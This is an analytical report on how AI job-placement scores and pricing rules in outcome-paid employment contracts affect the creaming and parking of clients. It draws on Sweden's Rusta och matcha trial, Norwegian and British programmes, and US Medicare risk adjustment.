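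Rambjer proves that, for employment services that want both to help the neediest and to raise employment, ranking people by job chance is the best rule only if added value falls steadily as job chance rises. This has to hold for every client, not just on average. Studies tend to find that people with poorer prospects gain more from programmes, but they compare broad groups. One of them, *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* (2017), used Swiss caseworkers' ratings of how employable their clients were.

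Other evidence suggests that predicted time out of work has little or no relation to how much services help. Liu and colleagues describe a study of one American system that scored benefit claimants from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to stay unemployed, and required high scorers to use services. The predicted length was generally unrelated to the effect of those services.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalyses five randomised trials, on subjects ranging from cash grants in India to class sizes in Tennessee. In most of them, people with worse prospects seemed to gain somewhat more, though little of this was statistically significant. In the one job-training trial, the estimated gain was about the same whatever people's prospects.

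#### The same example with a placement score

In the first version of the example, the Bens have both the higher job chance and the higher added value, so a tool that ranks clients by placement probability would pick the right half by luck. Now suppose that costs and payments stay the same, but the clients who gain 4 points are easy to place, with a job chance of 60%, and those who gain 12 points are hard to place, with a job chance of 20%.

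| Who gets help | Placement rate of those helped | Jobs in total | Jobs the help caused | Profit on the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | n/a | 40 | 0 | £0 |
| Everyone | 48% | 48 | 8 | £0 |
| The 50 easy clients | 64% | 42 | 2 | −£10,000 |
| The 50 hard clients | 32% | 46 | 6 | £10,000 |

A provider that trusts the placement score helps the easy clients, which produces two extra jobs and loses the provider £10,000. Of the 32 helped clients who find work, 30 would have done so anyway. The provider may never find out, because it spends £20,000 on help and receives £160,000 in outcome payments, which looks like an eightfold return. A supplier could present the placement rates, 64% among clients who got help and 20% among those who did not, as proof that the tool works.

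With an accurate estimate of added value, the same provider would profit by helping the hard clients and leaving the easy ones to find work themselves, which is close to what most commissioners want. In this version of the example, the harm comes from a manager who mistakes a client's chance of finding work for added value.

#### Which kind of tool providers are likely to have

For now, a provider is much more likely to have a placement score than a score for added value. Sharma and Wilder used the information collected in the five trials to predict who would gain most. Their predictions clearly beat a ranking by need only in the trial on class sizes. When they simulated much better predictions by giving the model part of each person's outcome in advance, choosing people by added value beat choosing them by need in all five trials. It usually still did when they deliberately biased the data.

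Better data could make added-value tools worth having, even without a perfect experiment. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) notes that public bodies have so far made little use of such methods.

### How low scores confirm themselves

The provider in the second version of the example helped everyone before it bought the placement tool. In its records, 64% of the easy clients and 32% of the hard clients found work, and a model trained on those records gives the same scores. The provider then parks the hard clients, and 20% of them find work. When the developer retrains the model on the new records, the hard clients' score falls to 20%.

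The gap between the two groups has grown from 32 to 44 points, although the clients are no different from before. The new score is accurate, since 20% of the hard clients find work. An accuracy test would not reveal a problem, and a manager could cite the score as a reason to keep parking the hard clients.

In this example the score stops falling at 20%, which is the hard clients' chance of finding a job without help. It could fall further if parking lengthens their unemployment and employers are less willing to hire them because of it.

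Zezulka and Genin call this a performative effect, meaning that using a prediction changes the outcomes it predicts. A developer who checks only the scores before launch will miss this effect. Zezulka and Genin cite a proof that a model that passes some common fairness tests in training will almost certainly fail them once people act on its predictions. They recommend estimating beforehand how a planned rule would change the gaps between groups.

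The feedback loop reverses when a service helps the people with the lowest scores. If the help works, more of them find jobs, and the next model underestimates how much help such people need. The Swedish agency acknowledges that its accuracy figures don't account for the help it gave.

A developer can avoid both loops by predicting two outcomes for each client, one with help and one without. But this requires recent records of similar clients in both situations. Once a provider has parked every hard client, its new records can't show a developer what help would do for them.

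### Acting on the scores

Sorting clients costs money. In the first version of the example, perfect sorting is worth £10,000, or £100 a client, and sorting that is right 65% of the time is worth £30 a client. A provider would not pay £40 for an extra hour of an adviser's time assessing each client, but it would pay a few pounds a client for software. Where the contract already requires a first assessment, though, the adviser's rating costs almost nothing. Software therefore makes the most difference where advisers' caseloads are too large for them to know their clients.

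Also, an AI tool can affect selection only if staff follow its scores, and often they don't. Swedish caseworkers overruled 9% of the recommendations to leave someone to search for work alone, but 54% of the recommendations to send someone to a programme. In a Swiss pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the most effective programme for each client. Most of the caseworkers ignored it, and employment did not change.

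A provider's manager can get round advisers' ability to overrule the score by using it to schedule appointments. If clients with low scores automatically get a fortnightly text message while others get an appointment, advisers have no recommendation to overrule.

Parking 50 clients frees about 500 hours of advisers' time. The provider turns those hours into profit only if it employs fewer advisers or gives each of them more clients. If it does neither, the hours go to other clients, and the total number of clients who find jobs could rise.

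### What the commissioner can see

In the first version of the example, suppose the Bens have a 30% chance of a job and the Caras 10%. With 100 clients, the commissioner sees 28 jobs if the provider helps everyone and 26 if it parks the Caras. Chance alone moves the total by about four either way, so the commissioner can't detect the parking. With 10,000 clients, the totals are 2,800 and 2,600, and chance moves them by only about 43. The commissioner could then detect the parking if it knew to expect 28%. But DWP's forecast for Restart's first clients was out by about 21 points, and an error of that size would hide a two-point shortfall.

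A record of each client's score and the hours of support they received would show whether a tool made selection worse. Outsiders rarely get to study such records. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audited a working public employment system using five years of real decisions, found few independent evaluations of systems in use. Researchers have more often studied models' predictions than how organisations used them.

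Software can also make selection easier to detect, because it usually leaves a record of how it scored each client, while an adviser's hunch leaves none. Rambjer could measure how far each caseworker strayed from the recommendations only because the agency had stored every score. If a provider keeps its scores and the commissioner can demand them, parking based on those scores is easier to prove than parking based on an adviser's instinct.

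### What help has to cost for parking to pay

The provider gains from parking only if costs fall within a certain range. In the first version of the example, helping a Cara brings in £200 and helping a Ben brings in £600. Helping a client the provider cannot classify brings in £400 on average.

| Cost of help per client | Jobs caused without a tool | Jobs caused with an accurate tool | Effect of the tool |
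|---|---|---|---|
| Under £200 | 8 | 8 | None |
| £200 to £400 | 8 | 6 | 2 fewer jobs |
| £400 to £600 | 0 | 6 | 6 more jobs |
| Over £600 | 0 | 0 | None |

If AI cuts the cost of help below £200, helping everyone is the most profitable choice again. At £150, the provider makes £25,000 by helping everyone and £22,500 by helping only the Bens. Cutting the cost from £400 to £300 isn't enough, because parking the Caras still earns £5,000 more than helping them.

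The third row of the table may be the more common case in a badly priced contract. If help costs £450, a provider that cannot sort its clients loses money on the average client and has no financial reason to help anyone. An accurate tool gives it a financial reason to help the Bens. The Caras get no help either way, so a larger share of help goes to easier clients, but nobody is worse off.

### The case that AI would reduce selection

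People who expect AI to reduce creaming and parking can argue that both exist because help is expensive and advisers' time is short. If software can write CVs, run practice interviews and search vacancies, a provider can afford to help clients it would otherwise have parked.

The argument is sound, but the savings would have to be large. Serco's figures for its CV software imply a saving of about 49 minutes, or 8% of ten hours, which would cut the cost of help from £400 to about £367. To cut it to £200, AI would have to replace half of the adviser's time without making the help less effective. A chatbot might cost £50 a client, but if it raised the chance of a paid outcome for a client like Cara by only half a percentage point, it would bring in £25 and the provider would have no reason to offer it. Software is also more likely to replace advisers' work on CVs and vacancies than home visits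 or help with debt, so the savings may be smallest for the clients who are hardest to help.

#### Less arbitrary decisions

People select clients too, and not always for good reasons. In Sweden, caseworkers sent between 3% and 29% of their clients to a programme, although each saw much the same mix of people. Some of that variation is chance, because some caseworkers handled few cases, but a client's prospects of getting help clearly depended on which caseworker their appointment slot gave them. In Norway, *The street level organisation in between employer needs and client needs* describes staff in the public employment service creaming clients by motivation, even though they earn no outcome payments.

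A score treats two clients with the same record alike, which is an improvement if the record describes them fairly. The Swedish score recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, and Rambjer estimates that only part of this gap reflected their different job chances. Caseworkers sent more natives to programmes, which changed the rates to 15.3% and 12.7%, but departing from the score lowered natives' employment. Software applies the same error consistently, so an unnoticed error does more harm to a particular group than caseworkers' many small inconsistencies, but an auditor can find it much more easily.

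#### Weak responses to money

If providers barely respond to outcome payments, a tool that shows them which clients are likely to bring payments should not change much. The near-identical results under the two kinds of pay in the Norwegian trial support this. Hernæs also reports that earlier Norwegian bonus schemes had no measurable effect, though the bonuses were small. In a Swedish trial, higher payments per participant did not improve results, while a larger outcome-based share may have helped a little.

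How reassuring this is depends on why providers responded so weakly. If professional standards and monitoring held them back, those would still apply after they bought a tool. But providers may also have held back because they could not tell which clients were worth helping, and a tool would remove that obstacle. The trials do not separate these explanations. Koning and Heinrich found more placements and some creaming after the Dutch change of contract, which suggests that providers do respond when the incentive is strong enough.

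#### Choosing the kind of help

The best evidence that such predictions can help people comes from a programme in which nobody could profit from selection. Between 2020 and 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly divided about 2,000 refugee cases (each a person or a family) into two halves. For one half, software recommended cantons, or regions, to raise the expected number of refugees in work. The other half received a random recommendation within the rules, which approximated normal practice. Neither the refugees nor the officials who placed them knew which kind of recommendation a case had received.

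Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, found that the matching software raised the share of months in work over three years by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3%. After three years, the share of cases with at least one adult in work was 5.2 points higher than the 47.7% without the software. The software produced these gains without data on education, past work or language skills.

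Both groups of refugees had identical quotas for each canton and each group of origin, so the Swiss software could not send more people to the strongest labour markets or leave anyone out. It could only find a better place for each case, whereas an outcome-paid provider can choose whom to help.

Employment services could use software in the same way, to decide which kind of help each client gets instead of whether they get any. *Active labour market policies for the long-term unemployed* (2021) gives simple rules for matching German clients to job-search and training programmes. A Swiss case study in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (2024) suggests that choosing programmes by their estimated effect on each person could significantly reduce long-term unemployment and the gap between men and women. According to the same study, a rule withholding support from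 people at high risk could widen that gap.

### The conditions that decide the matter

A commissioner can judge a particular tool under a particular contract by looking at five conditions:

- **The cost of help against the price.** Parking becomes profitable when help costs more than it brings in for the clients who gain least, but less than it brings in for the average client. A tool matters most in that range.
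- **What the provider does now.** A provider that helps everyone has more to lose from sorting than one whose advisers already sort clients by colour.
- **What the score predicts.** A placement score does the most damage when the clients who are hard to place are also the ones who gain most from help.
- **Where the saved hours go.** Hours that move to other clients can produce more jobs, while cuts in staff cannot.
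- **What the commissioner can check.** A provider takes little risk by parking clients if nobody outside can see the scores or the hours.

Later Work Programme contracts, under which advisers already sorted clients, would have done badly on most of these. Better software might have made the sorting more accurate, but large caseloads and thin margins would have given providers a strong incentive to use it to park more people. A buyer using such a contract should assume that a placement tool will make selection worse unless the provider can show otherwise.

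Contract terms as mild as Norway's give less reason to suspect that an AI tool would make selection worse, though no trial has tested such terms with a tool in use. Whatever the terms, the commissioner has little control over how well the software predicts, but it does control the prices, the service it requires for every client and the records it can inspect.

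## Setting higher prices for harder clients

A commissioner's most direct tool against parking is to pay more for harder clients. In the example of Anna, Ben and Cara, raising the outcome payment from £4,000 to £7,000 for everyone cost £63,500 for each extra job. If the commissioner pays £7,000 only for Cara, its expected bill for the three rises from £4,520 to £5,180. Helping Cara then raises the provider's expected income by £420 and costs £400, so the provider has a reason to help her. The commissioner spends an extra £660 for an expected 0.06 extra jobs, or £11,000 for each extra job.

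This works only if the commissioner can identify clients like Cara. Suppose one person like Anna is placed in the higher-priced group for every four like Cara. The commissioner then pays an extra £1,800 for a job Anna would probably have found alone, and the cost of each extra job rises to £18,500. If there are equal numbers of each, the cost is £41,000.

### Benefit type, statistical levels or an individual score

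The simplest method is to group clients by the benefit they claim, as Britain's Work Programme mostly did. The commissioner already holds this information, bidders can forecast the size of each group, and a provider cannot change a client's benefit by filling in a form. But benefit type is a poor guide to a client's chance of finding work. Carter and Whitworth found that almost all the variation was within the groups, so many clients with very different chances had the same price.

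A commissioner can instead calculate an official score for each client and divide the scores into a few levels with one price each. Two levels may be enough to bring much of the benefit. Andersson and colleagues calculated that moving from one price to two in Swedish personal assistance would substantially reduce the losses of the municipalities that serve the users private firms refuse. Their model assumes that the payer knows how costly each user is, which is reasonable when applicants submit detailed information about their disabilities and where they live. A commissioner knows much less about a client's chance of finding a job. Levels also create cut-offs, so two nearly identical clients can have different prices.

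The third method sets a price for each client directly from the score. One simple formula is £1,200 divided by the job chance:

| | Job chance | Outcome payment | Expected income without help | Extra income from ten hours of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | £2,000 | £1,200 | £100 |
| Ben | 30% | £4,000 | £1,200 | £600 |
| Cara | 8% | £15,000 | £1,200 | £900 |

A provider paid this way has no reason to prefer any of the three clients at intake, and it profits from helping both Ben and Cara. The commissioner's expected bill is £5,100, slightly less than when it paid £7,000 for Cara alone.

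The formula magnifies errors in low scores. If Cara's true job chance is 16% rather than 8%, the provider can expect £2,400 for leaving her alone, twice what the commissioner intended. The same eight-point error for Anna would add only £160. Price levels limit the overpayment because the top price is fixed.

All three methods pay more for clients with a low chance of finding a job, but the provider's effort depends on how much its help would raise that chance. If ten hours of help raised Cara's chance by only two percentage points, even a £15,000 payment would add only £300 to the provider's expected income, which would not cover the cost of those hours.

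### Sweden's price table

Sweden used levels in Rusta och matcha ("equip and match"). Its public employment service launched the programme in 32 municipalities in March 2020 and extended it to the whole country by the end of 2021. More than 70,000 people took part in 2022. Clients chose their provider from a list of independent providers, mostly private, which had up to 12 months to get each client into work or education. *En effektutvärdering av arbetsförmedling med fristående leverantörer* (Egebark, Laun and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account. It is the official evaluation by IFAU, the government's institute for evaluating labour market policy.

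The agency calculated each person's chance of finding a job from about 30 variables, including gender, education, municipality and past unemployment, and compared it with cut-offs that depended on how long the person had been registered. People with the best chances were supposed to look for work largely on their own, and people with the worst were supposed to get more intensive support from the agency. Those in between went to a provider in level A, B or C, with A for the best chances and C for the worst. Swedish law does not let a statistical tool make the decision, so a caseworker made the final decision. Caseworkers could reject a recommended referral if they gave a reason, but they could rarely refer someone the tool had ruled out.

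| Level | Daily fee (kronor) | Fee over 12 months | Outcome payment | Maximum per client | Outcome share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 14,520 | 20,300 | 34,820 | 58% |
| B, model 1 | 62 | 16,368 | 32,400 | 48,768 | 66% |
| B, model 2 | 75 | 19,800 | 25,000 | 44,800 | 56% |
| C | 90 | 23,760 | 38,000 | 61,760 | 62% |

The annual fees correspond to 264 paid days. A provider earned the outcome payment when a client started a job or course that lasted at least four months, or half the payment if the job or course was part-time but at least 50% of full-time. Subsidised jobs counted in full. The provider also received the rest of the 12 months' fee with the outcome payment, so it lost none of the fee by placing a client early.

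These prices changed which clients would bring a provider more money. Among people near the top cut-off whom the agency kept, 48% reached lasting work or education within 14 months, compared with 33% near the bottom cut-off. Using those figures as rough job chances, a provider doing only the minimum for a full year could expect about 24,300 kronor from a level A client and 36,400 from a level C client. At level A prices, the level C client would have brought in only 21,300. The price levels therefore removed the financial reason to avoid harder clients at intake, and may have gone further than necessary.

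The levels should also have changed who got help. If ten hours of an adviser's time cost 4,000 kronor, a provider recovers that cost in level A only by raising the client's chance of an outcome by at least 20 percentage points, compared with about 11 in level C.

### A trial built into the cut-offs

People just above a cut-off are much like people just below it, so the agency and IFAU built a trial into the programme. They marked out a zone around each cut-off, and a computer chose between the two neighbouring options with equal probability for anyone whose score fell inside it. This was done for 241,171 people from September 2020 to December 2022.

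| Zone | Options | People |
|---|---|---|
| Top cut-off | Limited support from the agency, or level A | 20,388 |
| Between A and B | Level A or level B | 62,294 |
| Between B and C | Level B or level C | 83,796 |
| Bottom cut-off | Level C, or more intensive support from the agency | 74,693 |

In the two middle zones, people on either side had the same chance of finding a job and differed only in their level, so comparing them shows whether a higher price improves a client's results. In the outer zones, the comparison is between the programme and the agency's own services.

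The agency also ranked the country's 72 delivery areas by size, put areas of similar size into different groups, and randomly chose which group would use model 1 for level B and which would use model 2. Model 1 tied more of the payment to results.

Just over half of the people the computer assigned to the programme were in it six months later. For about 55% of those who were not, the caseworker had judged the programme unsuitable, often because the person had a job or course starting within 30 days or was not yet well enough to look for work. Others had left the agency before they could start. Egebark and colleagues compared everyone by their original assignment, as the Norwegian trial did, so these absences dilute the measured effects but do not bias the comparison.

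### Higher prices did not improve results

The effects in the table are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. "Lasting work" means at least four months of roughly full-time earnings, and "employed" means earning more than a very small amount, both according to tax records.

| Outcome | Share without the change | Effect of a higher level | Effect of a larger outcome share |
|---|---|---|---|
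| Lasting work within 14 months | 40% | +0.6 (0.4) | +1.2 (0.9) |
| Lasting work or education within 14 months | 42% | +0.7 (0.4) | +1.5 (0.8) |
| Employed after 6 months | 43% | −0.2 (0.3) | +1.1 (0.6) |
| Employed after 12 months | 47% | −0.1 (0.3) | +0.9 (0.4) |
| Employed after 18 months | 50% | 0.0 (0.4) | +1.2 (0.8) |

Clients assigned a higher price did no better than similar clients assigned a lower one. Their earnings over the first year were 538 kronor lower, well within the margin of error. Comparing A with B and B with C separately gave the same result.

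Since a little under half of the clients ended up in the level the computer had chosen, the effect on participants could be about twice as large, roughly between a loss of half a percentage point and a gain of three points in the chance of lasting work. Moving a client up one level cost the agency about 8,200 kronor on average if the client stayed the full year. Even at the top of the range, each extra person in lasting work would have cost about 270,000 kronor.

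#### Why the money made no difference

The immediate reason is that providers seem to have given clients in different levels much the same help. IFAU's earlier survey of participants, from autumn 2022, found no difference in support between the levels. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe trials before they analyse them, the contract required a 30-minute individual meeting every two weeks and one further activity a week for clients in every level. The agency was relying on the prices to make providers do more for clients in level C.

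One possible explanation is that the level also told the provider how hard the agency thought the client would be to place. Suppose a provider in a model 1 area believes that ten hours of help would raise a typical level B client's chance of placement by 15 percentage points, but a typical level C client's by only 10. The help would bring in an average of 4,860 kronor for the B client and 3,800 for the C client, and it costs 4,000. The provider would then help a client labelled B but not the same client labelled C, even though level C pays more. Egebark and colleagues point out that the trial measures the combined effect of the price and this signal. A commissioner could separate the two effects by paying a supplement for randomly chosen clients and telling providers that the choice was random.

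The price steps may also have been too small. The outcome payment in level C was almost double that in level A, but the trial only compared neighbouring levels for the same kind of client, and the payment rose by 17% to 60% from one level to the next. Providers may have found it cheaper to run one standard service for everyone than to design three.

Alternatively, extra help from these providers may not have added much for anyone, in which case no reasonable price would have made it worthwhile.

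The trial therefore shows that moderate price differences did not move effort towards harder clients, but not whether they kept providers willing to serve those clients at all. If providers had been paid the level A price for every client, they might have closed offices in areas with many level C clients. The trial could not have detected this because it compared only clients who had already entered the programme.

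#### The larger outcome share

Clients in areas with the larger outcome share did slightly better on all five measures in the table, and their earnings over 12 months were 2,186 kronor higher. But only the difference in employment after 12 months is statistically significant by the usual test, and it is one of nine results the researchers examined. Egebark and colleagues describe it as only an indication.

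Model 1 also paid more in total for a success than model 2, 48,768 kronor against 44,800, so the gain may come from the larger reward and not from the share itself. But if a third of clients reach an outcome, model 1 costs the agency slightly less, about 27,200 kronor per client who stays the full year against about 28,100 for model 2.

Hernæs found no improvement over hourly pay in the Norwegian trial, where 80% of the payment depended on results. Hernæs states that the trial rules out employment effects of one percentage point in either direction, which would make a gain as large as the Swedish one unlikely. But the standard error of 1.6 points implies a wider margin, so the two trials may not conflict. Neither shows that tying more of the payment to results gets more people into work.

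### Whether the programme itself helped

Results in the outer zones were discouraging. Being assigned to a provider raised the chance of lasting work by 1.2 percentage points (standard error 1.0) for people near the top cut-off and by 0.3 points (standard error 0.5) for people near the bottom. Assignment also made people near the bottom 0.9 points more likely to be employed after six months, but the difference had vanished by 12 months. The programme cost 46% more than the agency's own services near the top cut-off and 71% more near the bottom, partly because the agency gave little help of any kind to many of the people it kept.

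In March 2026, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, the main employers' federation, published a reanalysis by Angelov and Daunfeldt (2026), *Effektutvärdering av fristående leverantörers matchningsinsatser*. The confederation wants private providers to have a larger role, and the report recommends considering this. Three of the seven researchers on the official evaluation had an interest too, since they worked for the agency whose services were used as the comparison.

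Angelov and Daunfeldt object that the evaluation measured the effect of being assigned to the programme, although its stated aim was to measure the effect of taking part. They estimate the effect of taking part for people whose participation depended on the draw, essentially by dividing the difference in results by the difference in participation, as Kay and Marlow did for the Work Programme. Near the top cut-off, participation differed by about 33 percentage points, so dividing by it roughly triples the estimated effect.

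Of the paper's 30 estimates, 24 are positive, and seven have a margin of error entirely above zero. For people near the top cut-off, the estimated gain in lasting work is 4.3 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 11.1. The paper rightly concludes that substantial benefits cannot be ruled out. The evidence is weaker for its claim that providers tend to get better results than the agency.

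Dividing an effect by the participation rate makes it larger, but widens the margin of error by the same factor. Assignment near the top cut-off cost an extra 5,765 kronor per person, so a gain of 1.2 percentage points comes to about 490,000 kronor for each additional person in lasting work. That figure stays the same when only participants are counted, because the cost and the gain both triple.

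Six of the seven positive results come from the employment agency's own registers, and the other comes from tax records. Two of the estimates that Angelov and Daunfeldt do not highlight have margins of error entirely below zero. Both involve education and are for people near the bottom cut-off. The reanalysis did not retest the price levels or the outcome share, so the findings on pricing come only from the official evaluation.

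### Selecting against the official score

Within any level, some clients have better prospects than the score suggests, and a provider with a better model than the commissioner's can look for them. Suppose the official score gives 100 level C clients a 30% chance of finding a job, and this is right on average. The provider's tool finds that 50 of them really have a 45% chance and the other 50 a 15% chance.

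| | True job chance | Expected outcome payment without help |
|---|---|---|
| What the price assumes | 30% | 11,400 kronor |
| The 50 better clients | 45% | 17,100 kronor |
| The 50 worse clients | 15% | 5,700 kronor |

If the provider attracts only the better 50, it collects 285,000 kronor more than the commissioner expected to pay for 50 such clients, without helping anyone. The other 50 go to its competitors, whose results then look worse.

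Such differences were probably not hard to find in Sweden, because the official score relied heavily on postcode statistics. Where clients choose their provider, a provider can take advantage of this without refusing anyone, for example by opening an office near a university or advertising in English to foreign engineers whom the score rates by their neighbourhood. Angelov and Daunfeldt regard such specialisation as a strength of the market, since a provider that knows an industry may place people in it faster. A good specialist and a provider that selects against the score look alike from the outside, because both get more clients into work than the clients' levels predict. Neither Swedish study compared providers, so they do not show how common such selection was.

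A more accurate score reduces the opportunity to select easy clients but doesn't remove it. That opportunity depends on how much more the provider knows about clients than the commissioner does, and AI tools that read interview notes could widen this gap even while the official score improves.

#### What happened in US Medicare

Private insurers in the United States can cover people who qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people, and the government pays them a fixed sum for each member. From 2004, the government tied that sum much more closely to members' recorded diagnoses so that insurers would stop preferring healthy people.

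Insurers responded by selecting on whatever the new formula left out. A 2014 study by Brown and colleagues found that they began to enrol people with higher risk scores, as intended, but these people cost less to treat than others with the same score. Costs vary more among sicker people, so insurers have more room to select profitable patients at high scores. The formula that divided £1,200 by the job chance had a similar weakness, because an error in a low job chance changed the price many times more than an equal error in a high one. Brown and colleagues found no sign that overpayments fell overall. But Andersson and colleagues note that in the study's motivating example the total cost is still lower with risk adjustment than with a single price, so selection against a finer score is not a reason to go back to one price.

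The second response was to change the score itself. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that members of private Medicare plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in the public scheme, because the plans recorded more diagnoses. Andersson and colleagues, citing a 2016 paper by Geruso and McGuire, describe a related problem. If a formula counts past treatments, a provider can raise its future payments by giving costlier treatment now.

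The parallel is limited because a Medicare insurer gains when a member is cheap to treat, while an employment provider gains mainly when a client finds work. The insurer's doctors also write the diagnoses that set the price, but the Swedish agency calculated the score before a provider met the client. Swedish providers could therefore choose clients who were easier to place than their scores implied, but had little opportunity to inflate the scores.

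### Who enters the data

That advantage disappears if a commissioner lets providers supply the facts behind the price. Suppose a provider could move a client from level B to level C by recording a health problem or poor Swedish. Under model 1, with a one in three chance of an outcome, the change would be worth about 9,300 kronor to the provider, including 7,400 in extra service fee that it would receive whether or not the client found a job. This could happen without fraud, since an adviser who asks more questions about health will honestly record more problems.

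The safest inputs to the score are facts recorded before the referral by someone with no stake in the price, such as tax records, past benefit claims and qualifications from education registers. A score that uses only these will miss much of what an adviser learns in conversation, which leaves a provider room to select easier clients. A commissioner can recover some of this information by having its own caseworker ask every client a few fixed questions before it chooses a provider, including how likely they think they are to find work. The score should then stay fixed while the client is with that provider, because a price that rises with the score during the contract rewards the provider for letting the client's prospects get worse.

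Time spent unemployed is the hardest factor to use in setting prices. It is a good predictor of whether a client will find a job, and a provider cannot falsify it, but a provider can lengthen it by not helping the client. If a parked client later returns to the programme, the score will place them in a higher-priced level. To avoid rewarding the first provider for this, the commissioner can pay it the original price if the same client returns to it.

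The records of results need the same care, because the commissioner uses them to build the next version of the score. In Sweden, the agency approved an outcome payment automatically if the client had deregistered because of work and did not register again within four months. If the client had disappeared from the register, the provider had to find them and ask for a certificate from the employer. Providers therefore had good reason to remind clients to report new jobs, while people who stayed with the agency's own service often left the register for unknown reasons although they had started work. Egebark and colleagues suggest this is partly why the registers showed gains that tax records did not. Angelov and Daunfeldt call this explanation speculation and point out that the agency uses the same registers to pay providers and, more recently, to end the contracts of weak ones.

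The official evaluation has not proved its explanation, but the incentive it describes is real. A score trained on the agency's registers could overstate the job chances of the types of client that providers often serve and understate those of the rest. A commissioner should train the score on tax records wherever possible, because they measure pay directly.

### When to update the prices

Prices go out of date when the labour market changes. If a recovery raises everyone's chance of finding a job by a fifth, a level C client's chance rises from 30% to 36%, and a provider can expect 2,280 kronor more for each such client it doesn't help. With 10,000 of these clients, the commissioner would pay nearly 23 million kronor more because of the recovery. In a recession, the same prices would make providers withdraw help because they would expect to earn too little from it.

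The commissioner cannot use final results to correct this quickly. A Swedish client had up to 14 months to start a job that then had to last four months, so the results for people referred in January 2021 were complete only in the middle of 2022. Data on employment after six months are available much sooner and could serve as an early warning.

Sweden changed its cut-offs often, to control the number of clients rather than to keep the prices accurate. The agency widened entry in December 2020 because too few people were joining. In August 2021 it closed the programme to people registered for less than 400 days, to save money, and in September it readmitted some of them. It then lowered the limit in steps to 250, 180 and 120 days. Providers had somewhat stronger clients in some periods and mostly long-term unemployed people in others. A commissioner that needs fewer clients would do better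 to change who is eligible and leave the price levels alone.

Updating prices too readily causes a different problem, because providers influence the results used to set the new prices. In the earlier example, 32% of hard-to-place clients found work when a provider helped them and 20% when it parked them. Under the £1,200 formula, the price is £3,750 if the score is based on the first figure and £6,000 if it is based on the second. Providers would therefore raise the price for a type of client at the next update by parking them, and lower it by helping them.

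Recalibrating the score on people whom no provider served avoids this. Sweden had such a group in its randomisation zones, but only near the outer cut-offs, and about 29% of those kept out at the top cut-off still joined the programme within a year. A commissioner could keep a small random sample of clients from every level out of the programme for a fixed period and compare their results with the score's predictions. If the score predicts 30% for 1,000 such people, chance will rarely move the result by more than three points, so a result of 36% would justify a new price.

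An annual update is a reasonable compromise. It lets a commissioner use a full year of early results, and bidders can plan for it if the contract sets out the method in advance. The new prices should apply only to new referrals, so that providers do not lose the income that pays for advisers they have already hired for current clients.

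## Paying for results above the expected level

Even with well-chosen price levels, a commissioner pays providers for jobs that clients would have found without help. It can avoid this by estimating how many of a provider's clients would have found work anyway and paying only for results above that number. It can also leave payments unchanged and rate providers by how their results compare with the estimate, so that clients can choose the better ones and the weakest lose their contracts.

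### Subtracting the expected jobs

The expected number of jobs is the sum of the clients' job chances. A hundred clients with a 28% chance each should get 28 jobs without help, so a provider whose clients get 31 has caused about three. In the earlier example, the 100 bookkeepers got 52 jobs against an expected 50, and the 100 long-term unemployed people got 20 against an expected 10. At £4,000 for every job, the bookkeepers' provider earns £208,000 and the other provider earns £80,000. At £20,000 for each job above the expected number, the bookkeepers' provider earns £40,000 and the other earns £200,000.

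For a single client, the commissioner pays the full price if the client finds a job and deducts the price times the job chance either way. The provider cannot change the deduction, so the effort condition stays the same. But the intake condition becomes:

service fee + (price × job chance) − (price × job chance) > minimum cost

The client's chance of finding a job cancels out, so any client is worth enrolling if the service fee covers the cost of the minimum service. Anna is worth no more to the provider than Cara.

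The commissioner can also afford a higher price per job. Suppose it pays a fee of £500 per client, which just covers the minimum service, and £7,000 for each job above the expected number. Help costs £400 per client, so the provider gains £650 by helping Ben and £20 by helping Cara, but loses £50 by helping Anna. The expected bill for all three is £2,970, compared with £8,330 when the commissioner paid £7,000 for every job and no fee.

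Mistakes in the official score still cost money, but a mistake of a given size now costs the same for every client. If Cara's official score is 8% but her true job chance is 16%, the provider gains £560 without improving her chances. The same eight-point error for Anna would also be worth £560. Under the formula that divided £1,200 by the job chance, the error was worth £1,200 for Cara.

The hard part is that a provider would owe the commissioner money if it placed fewer people in jobs than expected, and few small firms would sign such a contract. The commissioner could set a minimum payment of zero, but it would then pay providers that did well by luck and recover nothing from those that did badly by luck.

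### What Sweden is considering

Arbetsförmedlingen, Sweden's public employment service, has the problem that this method addresses. In *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna* (2026), its February report to the government, the agency estimates that 25% to 30% of the clients in Rusta och matcha would have gone into work or education with no help. A provider can therefore earn fees and outcome payments without improving clients' outcomes, and the easiest way to earn more is to enrol more clients. Some providers made the same complaint when the agency surveyed them.

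In April 2023 the agency replaced the version of the programme that IFAU had evaluated. It now pays half the outcome payment when a client has spent three months in work or education and the other half after six. Outcome payments make up about 45% of what providers receive, down from 55% in the earlier version. The agency is studying a rise to 70%, mostly through a larger payment at six months. It wants providers to make a profit only if their results exceed what their clients' job chances would predict.

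A larger outcome share would not achieve that on its own. The average client costs the agency 19,520 kronor, and 31% of clients reach the three-month mark. Suppose the agency keeps that average cost and makes a single payment per outcome, and that 28% of clients would have succeeded anyway.

| Outcome share | Fee per client | Average outcome income per client | Total for a provider that adds nothing | Shortfall against the average provider |
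|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10,736 kronor | 8,784 kronor | 18,670 kronor | 850 kronor |
| 70% | 5,856 kronor | 13,664 kronor | 18,198 kronor | 1,322 kronor |

Even at 70%, a provider that adds nothing loses only about 1,300 kronor per client, because 28 of every 31 outcomes would have happened anyway. At the 400 kronor an hour assumed earlier, that pays for little more than three hours of an adviser's time. Clients currently get about seven hours of support a month, though some of it may be in groups, which would cost less. So a provider could still save more by cutting help than it would lose in outcome payments.

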